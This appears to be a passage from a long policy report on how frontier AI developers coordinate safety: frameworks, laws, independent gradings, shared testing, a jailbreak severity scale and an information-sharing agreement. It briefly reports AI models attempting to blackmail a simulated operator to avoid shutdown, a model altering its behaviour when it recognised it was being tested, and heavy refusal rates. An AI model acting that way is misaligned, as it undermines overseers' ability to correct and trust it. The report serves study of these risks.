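The February 2026 revision was much more important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the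 pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The current policy still has two firm promises to delay. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models that meet the threshold for automated AI research. Neither covers the situation that motivated the rewrite, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its leadership.

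In April 2025, OpenAI had added its own clause saying it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

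By February 2026, three of the Forum's members had made parts of their frameworks depend on what their rivals do. This is a good argument for a joint body, because each company needs reliable information about the others' safeguards before it can act on those parts. Anthropic lists advocacy through industry groups as one way it will promote its recommendations, and suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review developers' safety arguments until governments do. SAFA's planners likewise hope to turn voluntary commitments into standards.

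Not every change made the frameworks more lenient. A public risk report every three to six months gives outsiders more to examine than a list of safety levels did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions, with evidence and limitations. When Anthropic has a model capable of automating AI research and removes important details from the public report, it must give a fuller version to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. That reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

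OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it thought the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the first version's highest threshold had covered models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI now covers the subject again in the framework it wrote for legal compliance, but it calls its approach exploratory and defines no capability levels for it.

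### Thresholds in practice in 2026

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI confirmed the assessment on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it has designated Critical.

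OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the threshold led the company to pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as the model generates text, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

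The company took these steps partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved one of its unreleased models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Safety frameworks focus mainly on the decision to release a model, but this damage happened before release. OpenAI is now revising its framework to combine safeguards for training and release.

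*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause but kept the option. The pause suggests that a weaker written commitment does not always mean less caution. However, competitors and the public cannot tell from the policy when the company will pause again. Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

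### The Forum's reports and the draft US standard

The Forum started publishing on frameworks after its members had begun writing them. Its brief on the components of a safety framework came out in November 2024, more than a year after Anthropic's policy, and one on thresholds followed three days before the Paris summit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* credits the organisation with "a key role in pioneering" frameworks. That seems overstated, because three developers already had frameworks by the Seoul summit. The Forum's contribution was to help companies compare their methods and agree on terms, which is useful because every company has its own names for similar thresholds.

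The Frontier Model Forum's technical report series covers most of the steps in a framework. The Forum published a report on capability assessments in April 2025, two in June, one on risk categories and thresholds and one on safeguards, and another in August on third-party assessments. The reports mainly explain how to carry out a framework in different kinds of organisation.

Work on biology came a little closer to a common rule. The Frontier Model Forum met every two months with biosafety experts inside and outside its member companies. In May 2025 it described an emerging consensus on a core threshold, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another brief dealt with how much to publish about biological tests, because detailed results might help an attacker. The Forum proposed three levels of information: what the general public can see, what trusted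 expert networks can see, and what a company should keep private.

In February 2026 the Forum applied the framework approach to advanced cyber risks in its fifth technical report. Cyber thresholds are difficult because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that state-linked groups were already using advanced agents in attacks, and that relatively unskilled criminals were profiting from AI-generated ransomware (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also described programmes that gave trusted defenders early access to strong cyber models. A developer whose model reaches a cyber threshold therefore has to decide whether to release it and who should have access.

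The Forum's work on frameworks continued after information sharing began, which is evidence that newer tasks did not replace the original remit. But the work slowed. Four of the five technical reports appeared between April and August 2025, and none of the six issue briefs published between January and July 2026 was about frameworks in general. The Forum may have finished the basic guidance and moved on to particular risks.

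Some of the work has also moved to a formal standards body. INCITS, a US committee that develops information technology standards, has a draft standard, INCITS 594, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. In June 2026, Meserole cited it as part of the effort to standardise frontier frameworks and said that the Forum contributes to standards work. Unlike a set of Forum reports, a published standard would give auditors and customers a common text to check a company against. It would still be voluntary unless a law or contract required companies to follow it.

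### What the law now requires

Regulators have made parts of this voluntary system compulsory. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws mostly require companies to have a process and disclose it, and let them choose their own thresholds.

| Rules | Main duties concerning frameworks | Choices left to the company |
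|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain major changes within 30 days | Where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Describe in detail how the company handles each required element | Much of the content of its safety measures |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office | Its risk levels, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny |

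California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. This is the biggest change from the voluntary system, in which a company could break its own rules without legal penalty. New York's law carries penalties of $1 million or more and creates an office to assess frontier models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). In Europe, the Act is binding, but companies can either sign the code or show compliance in another way. Meta was the only Forum member that declined to sign.

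But a company can meet these duties in a separate document. OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* a response to baseline legal requirements and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in a separate compliance framework and describes its main policy as voluntary. This separation allows a company to set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them. Some of the best-known promises may therefore not be in the document that a regulator can most easily enforce.

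European rules have nevertheless influenced the content of companies' frameworks as well as their form. The code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, and OpenAI included it in its legal framework after dropping persuasion from its voluntary one. Companies have less freedom to remove a risk from their frameworks when a regulator specifies which risks to cover.

### Independent gradings

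Outside assessors have found the frameworks incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would accept or specified when they would stop development. A company that adopted every good practice found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another, which the Forum is well placed to encourage.

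The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, uses a broader method. For its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on their general safety and security practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received a D or D−. The institute found the largest gaps between the top three and the others in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

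Both scores are evidence about transparency and planning, but neither measures how likely a company is to cause a disaster. A company can lose marks for being secretive about good practice, or gain them for a well-written plan that it later ignores. In both gradings, even the leaders fall well short in these areas. Meta's low grade also shows that membership of the Forum does not guarantee practices close to those of the best-rated members.

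### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research. Several of these commitments resemble ones American companies made to the White House in 2023.

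The Chinese commitments differ from the Seoul commitments mainly in having no capability thresholds. Signatories do not have to say what level of danger would be intolerable, or promise to withhold a model that exceeds it. Without a threshold, outsiders can check whether a company tests its models but not whether it responds properly to the results. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, accepted the stronger Seoul terms but was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the 2025 assessment graded.

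In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and Chinese developers could use it to set their own thresholds. The Forum has no Chinese members, so its efforts to align frameworks do not directly include some of the competitors whose behaviour could lead American companies to weaken theirs.

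## 2023 to 2026: shared red-teaming and testing standards

A safety framework depends on the tests a company uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. Companies mostly design these tests themselves, so two developers can both report that their safeguards work but mean different things. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, points out that developers usually compared a new model with their own previous one. Customers can learn from such a comparison whether a company has improved, but not whether its model is safer than a rival's.

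A test's result can depend on whether testers disguise harmful questions and whether they leave the developer's filters on. The number of attempts also matters a lot. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an outside comparison, gave a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks nearly always fail and others often work. Still, a company that published only the one-attempt figure would appear much safer than one that published the 50-attempt figure.

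FAR.AI avoided this problem by running the same attacks on four frontier models under the same conditions. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. These results are much better evidence of a difference between the models than four separate company reports would be, although finding no jailbreak does not prove that none exists.

Companies can agree on testing to different degrees. They can share a vocabulary, so that a term such as "red-teaming" refers to the same activity at each company. They can share methods, which means running the same tests under the same conditions and scoring the answers the same way. They can also agree on a pass mark, which defines the results that are good enough for a release.

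### Definitions and guidance on evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum began by defining red-teaming. It published *What is Red Teaming?* on 24 October 2023, three months after companies publicly promised to red-team their models in the White House commitments. The paper defined red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. This definition covers both a virologist who questions a model for weeks and a program that sends it thousands of prompts overnight. Companies could therefore truthfully say they had red-teamed their models even if the work they had done was not comparable.

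The Forum's next briefs covered evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. It published early best practices in July 2024 and two taxonomies that December, one for pre-release tests in general and one for biological safety tests. A taxonomy helps readers tell what kind of evidence a company has, such as answers to written questions or a laboratory study.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations vary greatly in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. Developers choose methods according to their resources, the abilities they expect the model to have and how they plan to deploy it. This makes sense for each company, because an expensive laboratory study of a weak model would waste money, but two companies following the guidance can produce results that are not comparable.

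Another difficulty is choosing the baseline, which is the help an attacker could get without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A company that compared the same model with today's search engines and open models would find less added danger. In June 2025 the Forum's members were still developing standard methods for assessing capabilities.

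The same problems arise in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member had published a framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk. However, the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* still lists shared evaluations and common approaches to thresholds among its aims. In July 2026 the Forum added a brief on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages. Such testing matters because a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language.

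### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. They arranged the exercise between themselves and published their findings on 27 August. Both companies ran the tests through the interfaces that outside developers use, and both relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' own behaviour.

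| | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, undermining of oversight |
| Favourable findings | The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall |
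| Unfavourable findings | The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse |

In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. The companies could agree on these numbers and still disagree about which models did better, since a doctor checking a dose might prefer a refusal, while someone looking for ideas might prefer a guess.

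Anthropic found that all the models, including its own, would at least sometimes try to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down, and that every model except OpenAI's o3 sometimes agreed with users when it should not have. Both Anthropic and OpenAI published results that put a competitor's model ahead of their own, which makes the reports more credible.

The companies said they were not aiming for an exact comparison. Each had developed its tests while working on its own models and had less experience with its rival's. The two sets of results also cover different subjects and cannot be combined into one ranking. All the models were already on sale, so neither company had to decide whether its rival's findings should delay a release.

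The exercise also depended on the companies keeping access to each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue. A standing agreement for mutual testing would better protect this work from commercial disputes.

### Questions with legitimate and harmful uses

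A dual-use prompt has both legitimate and harmful uses. A hospital's security staff and a criminal might both ask a model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network. If the model refuses everyone, it fails the security staff, who probably ask far more often.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum disclosed that it had used its members' information-sharing agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. They include documents on emerging practices for what models should answer, and datasets for testing whether models follow them. In this case, the newer work on confidential sharing contributed to the older work on testing.

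The Forum has made little else about these resources public. Its February update does not include the number of prompts, sample questions or scoring rules. The Forum hoped to share more later in 2026, but none of the briefs and reports it had listed by the end of July has a title on the subject. It has good reasons to be cautious, because a collection of dangerous questions with model answers could help an attacker, and a test loses much of its value once its questions enter a model's training data. But outsiders cannot judge whether the members have drawn the line sensibly, or whether they all use the datasets.

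The public alternatives show how much there is to settle. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which it intends to block completely.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which it expects to block until it can limit access to known professionals.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, of which it allows many but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
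- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, which it blocks only by mistake.

For the high-risk group, Anthropic thinks the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in who is doing it and with what authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases refusal decisions on the technical content of a request rather than the user's stated purpose. It weighs how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous and complex that attack is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by lying about his job. But a content-based rule treats an authorised tester and a criminal alike if they send the same request, so developers still need a way to verify trusted users.

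Testers also need to score harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests separately. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend scoring what the user asked separately from what the model provided, and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) gave violating answers to 44% of their 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. These percentages depend on Scale's definition of a violation, and the article advises testers to agree on a definition before they start.

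### A common rating for jailbreaks

A dispute in June 2026 showed why developers and governments needed a common way to describe jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that Amazon researchers reportedly got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several less capable models could reproduce the demonstrations. The dispute was therefore more about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers already had than about whether it worked.

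Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks on 30 June, when it announced that Fable 5 would return. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to give selected organisations a strong cyber model for defensive work. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described the detailed draft on 3 July.

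The Frontier Model Forum's own version was public by 10 November 2026, the date of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the framework as version 1.0 and names no individual authors. Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked the Forum's staff and security experts from the member companies for the work. The announcement includes endorsements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

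The framework scores a jailbreak in four categories, which closely match those in Anthropic's draft. The table lists both sets of names and what low and high scores mean in the draft.

| Forum's category | Anthropic's name | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model greatly speeds up the work of experts |
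| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

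The Forum combines the scores into tiers. Anthropic's draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS): CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, assessors rate it CJS-0. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

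Suppose a researcher finds a way past a model's safeguards after months of specialist work and tells only the developer. The model then finds serious flaws in many kinds of business software that no other available tool can find, and its answers would save an expert weeks. Under Anthropic's rules, capability gain gets 4, the highest score, and breadth also scores high. Ease of weaponisation scores low because the technique needs many skilled attempts, and discoverability scores 0 because the researcher has kept it confidential. The total is well below the maximum, but the assessors could still raise the level if, for example, one of the flaws was in software that most hospitals use.

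A month later, someone posts a simpler version online that works on the first try. The two low scores rise to their maximum, and the jailbreak is now rated critical although the model has not changed. Two years after that, free scanning tools can find all the same flaws, so capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

A baseline that moves in this way is useful for deciding what to repair first, but less so for judging whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous. A jailbreak's rating can fall simply because rival models have become equally capable. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem. The two companies use similar language about added capability but would measure it from different starting points.

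*Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system from the AI security programme 0DIN, gives a jailbreak a higher score when it works on more companies' models, while Anthropic's draft gives a lower score for capability gain when other widely available models can already provide the same help. A technique that defeats ten similar models could therefore look very serious under 0DIN's system and less so under Anthropic's.

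Resilient Cyber's main technical objection is that a single score does not account for how the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to set repair deadlines, even though the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. Companies could make the same mistake with the Forum's framework if they treated its ratings as a complete measure of risk.

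The newsletter also doubts that companies should maintain the scale used to rate their own models. It prefers a body with wider participation, such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, but the concern about credibility is fair, because a company that has just suffered an embarrassing jailbreak has a reason to prefer a low rating.

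The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. If trained assessors often put the same jailbreak on different levels, the framework will give companies a common vocabulary but not a reliable way to rate jailbreaks. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

### What the tests can miss

Even a well-designed common test can become obsolete. When most new models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a May 2026 finding by the British AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete by themselves had been doubling every few months. At that rate, a test may become too easy before a standards committee approves it. CSIS recommends that developers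 disclose the limits of their results instead of presenting a score as a full measure of risk.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. The Frontier Model Forum warned in April 2025 that future capabilities might make assessments less reliable. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the test. Shared testing methods do not solve this problem, and models may recognise a widely used test more easily.

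The tested company usually also decides which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish. MLCommons tested 39 models and found that none did as well under jailbreak attacks as in its ordinary safety tests, so a company that reported only the ordinary result would overstate its model's safety. The benchmark's October 2025 working paper, MLCommons (2025), had contributors from Google, Nvidia, RAND and many universities, which makes it less dependent on any one developer. Outside researchers can also find flaws that companies miss, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that these researchers still need effective channels for reporting them.

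By late 2026 several outside organisations were publishing comparisons of their own. Gray Swan had run its private tests for chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common attacks. The index also covers whether models answer harmless requests. Customers can now compare many models on the same test, but the organisations measure different things, so a model could rank high on one list and lower on another.

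### No common pass mark

The Forum's members now use a fairly consistent vocabulary for evaluations, safeguards and jailbreaks, but they only partly share methods. The jailbreak framework is a first version that still needs testing, and the dual-use datasets are mostly not public. The members have not published a common pass mark. Even a critical jailbreak rating would not require a company to withdraw a model, fix it by a certain date or tell a regulator.

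The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to promise to notify authorities when a model crosses one. In July 2026, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, called for industry-wide safety standards (Revell, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, 2026).

A pass mark is harder to agree on than a definition because some company's model will fail. That company would lose sales while its rivals carried on, and both it and competition authorities might suspect the rivals of choosing a standard that suited their own models. The members would also have to decide how much danger is acceptable in return for a model's benefits, which is a judgement about public safety as well as testing. The Forum wrote in its 2025 report on thresholds that this decision requires inclusive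 public discussion, but its board consists entirely of company representatives.

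## March 2025 to mid-2026: the information-sharing agreement

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn one another about weaknesses and attacks, though they have no common standard for when a model is safe enough to release. The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. All six members signed it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what competitors could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers major risks to national security and public safety, not more general problems such as bias or false answers.

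### What the companies may share

Information shared under the agreement has to fit one of three categories. The examples in the table are illustrative, but each matches a type of information that the Forum lists.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak that gets past a model's filters on weapons |
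| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | The internet addresses an attacker used while trying to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | A test result showing that a new model can carry out a cyberattack by itself |

A company probably takes the greatest commercial risk when it shares information about a capability of concern, because it may have to tell its rivals what an unreleased model can do. Disclosing a jailbreak is embarrassing but reveals less about the company's plans, and the information is directly useful to other companies if the jailbreak also works on their models.

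The threats category covers attacks on models, but not every harmful use of them. It might exclude a fraudster who pays for an ordinary account and asks for help writing persuasive emails, because he has not attacked the model. Adversarial distillation, which some members began to detect jointly in 2026, fits the category more easily when the attacker uses false accounts or evades a block.

The Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses of shared information in its May 2026 issue brief. Companies may use what they receive to detect attackers, prepare for incidents, test models, strengthen safeguards and monitoring, fix flaws in their own systems, do safety research and write internal safety policies. They may also use it in "safety-specific" model development, for example by generating artificial training examples that close a known safety gap.

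This last use is the closest to ordinary product development. A company that receives a thousand jailbreaks is clearly allowed to train its model to refuse them. But examples that teach a model to recognise insecure code may also make it better at programming. Only the recipient knows how it used the examples, so the restriction depends largely on trust between competitors.

### How the exchange works

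The Forum has said little about its procedures. It has built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange, and it brings together the teams that work on each risk. While developing the agreement, it tried briefings based on its members' publications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies.

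Unlike the financial sector's FS-ISAC, the Forum has not published its operating rules, and the text of the agreement is not public. The Forum has not said whether a member can send a warning anonymously, how quickly warnings reach the other members, or what happens to a company that misuses them. Anonymity would offer little protection anyway, because each recipient would know that the warning came from one of five companies.

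A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* wondered how the agreement would be enforced, if at all, but thought a private channel could be valuable. Company lawyers and communications staff might let researchers show other labs worrying results that they would not approve for publication. This is an advantage of confidentiality, but it also means the public may never see those results.

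### The first year's exchanges

On 16 February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the exchanges had supported members' efforts to make their models safer and more secure. In May it went further and credited the exchanges with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

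These statements show that the members use the agreement, but not how much it has achieved. The Forum has not disclosed how many warnings the companies sent, whether all six contributed, or how long a typical warning took to arrive. Nor has it described a case in which one company's warning allowed another to stop an attack. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account could show attackers which of their methods the companies had noticed. But annual totals would reveal very little to attackers, and they would let outsiders see whether the companies share warnings often or only occasionally.

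The Forum's next priority was to include companies outside its membership. It planned a voluntary pilot that would start with other frontier developers, and hoped to set up further channels with governments and others later. In May it was still working on this expansion and had not named any outside participant. Each new participant would bring new information but also make confidentiality harder to maintain. Existing members might share less if they didn't know the newcomers well.

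### What a warning is worth

Suppose an attacker wants a model's help with a crime and tries five labs in turn. Each lab has an independent 30% chance of stopping him. If the labs never share information, he succeeds at 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 of them on average.

Now suppose the first lab to detect him warns the others immediately, and they all block him. He can succeed at a lab only if that lab and every earlier one fail to detect him. His average number of successes falls to

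0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.9.

Sharing prevents almost half of his successes, even though no lab has become any better at detecting him. The benefit is uneven, however:

| Lab, in the order he tries them | Chance that he succeeds without sharing | Chance that he succeeds with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 49% |
| Third | 70% | 34% |
| Fourth | 70% | 24% |
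| Fifth | 70% | 17% |

The first lab gains nothing. If attackers usually start with the most capable model, its developer will give more help than it receives.

A lab that catches an attacker has already protected itself, so its warning helps only the other labs. Sending the warning takes staff time and may reveal a weakness. If attackers try the five labs in random order and every lab shares warnings, each lab faces a 39% chance that a given attacker succeeds there. If one lab reads every warning but never sends any, its own risk stays at 39%, while the risk to each of the other four rises to 44%. A company therefore has little selfish reason to contribute in the short term. It has more reason in the long term, because the others may notice that it sends no warnings and stop helping it.

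The savings are smaller under less favourable assumptions. If two of the five labs stay outside the arrangement, the attacker succeeds at 2.9 labs on average, which is a good argument for the Forum's planned pilot. If he attacks all five at once, warnings arrive too late and the average returns to 3.5. Sharing helps most when the labs notice different things and pass on their warnings quickly, and it achieves nothing if they all miss the same things.

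Sharing information can also spread false alarms. A security researcher might have accounts with all five labs, each of which has a 2% chance of mistaking her for an attacker. If the labs act separately, the chance that she loses all five accounts is about three in a billion. If one lab's alarm blocks her everywhere, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. She may also find it hard to appeal, because four of the labs would have acted on evidence they did not collect.

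Labs can protect a user flagged by mistake by treating a warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Suppose a warning raises a lab's chance of stopping a real attacker from 30% to 60%. He then succeeds at about 2.8 labs on average, compared with 1.9 if the labs block him automatically after a warning and 3.5 if they share no warnings. The Forum has not said whether its members block accounts based on one another's warnings.

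Too many warnings can also do harm by using up investigators' time. The Forum calls information "noise" when it arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. The need to avoid noise is one of its main arguments for keeping the agreement narrow.

### Antitrust, trade secrets and export controls

Two rivals that discuss a jailbreak could easily move on to the release dates of their next models. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices or output, and a joint decision to delay a product or refuse a customer might look like such an agreement even if the motive was safety. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance. The narrow categories and permitted uses help by giving lawyers a clear line between safety information and business plans.

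Some legal uncertainty remains. In June 2026, more than a year after the companies signed the agreement, the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allows. The testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), also asked for clarity about when the public can obtain sensitive material that companies voluntarily give to government agencies.

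Sharing information can also expose trade secrets. A useful report on a jailbreak may have to explain how the company's filters work and why they failed. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company therefore needs enforceable confidentiality terms before it tells a rival, though those terms can't make the rival's engineers forget what they have read.

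Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technical information to foreign countries, and sometimes to foreign nationals inside the United States. AI companies employ researchers from many countries and have offices abroad. A detailed file on how a model helps with a weapon could therefore create a legal problem if a foreign national or someone in an overseas office opened it. This risk became harder to dismiss in June 2026, when the government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 at short notice.

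Companies also hesitate to give information to the government because journalists, competitors and others can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. A company that tells one agency about a near miss also has to consider whether regulators at another will use that as evidence against it.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The main American law on these problems is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress passed it after discussing the need for legal protection with interested parties, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act lets companies share signs of a cyber threat, and measures against it, with one another or the federal government.

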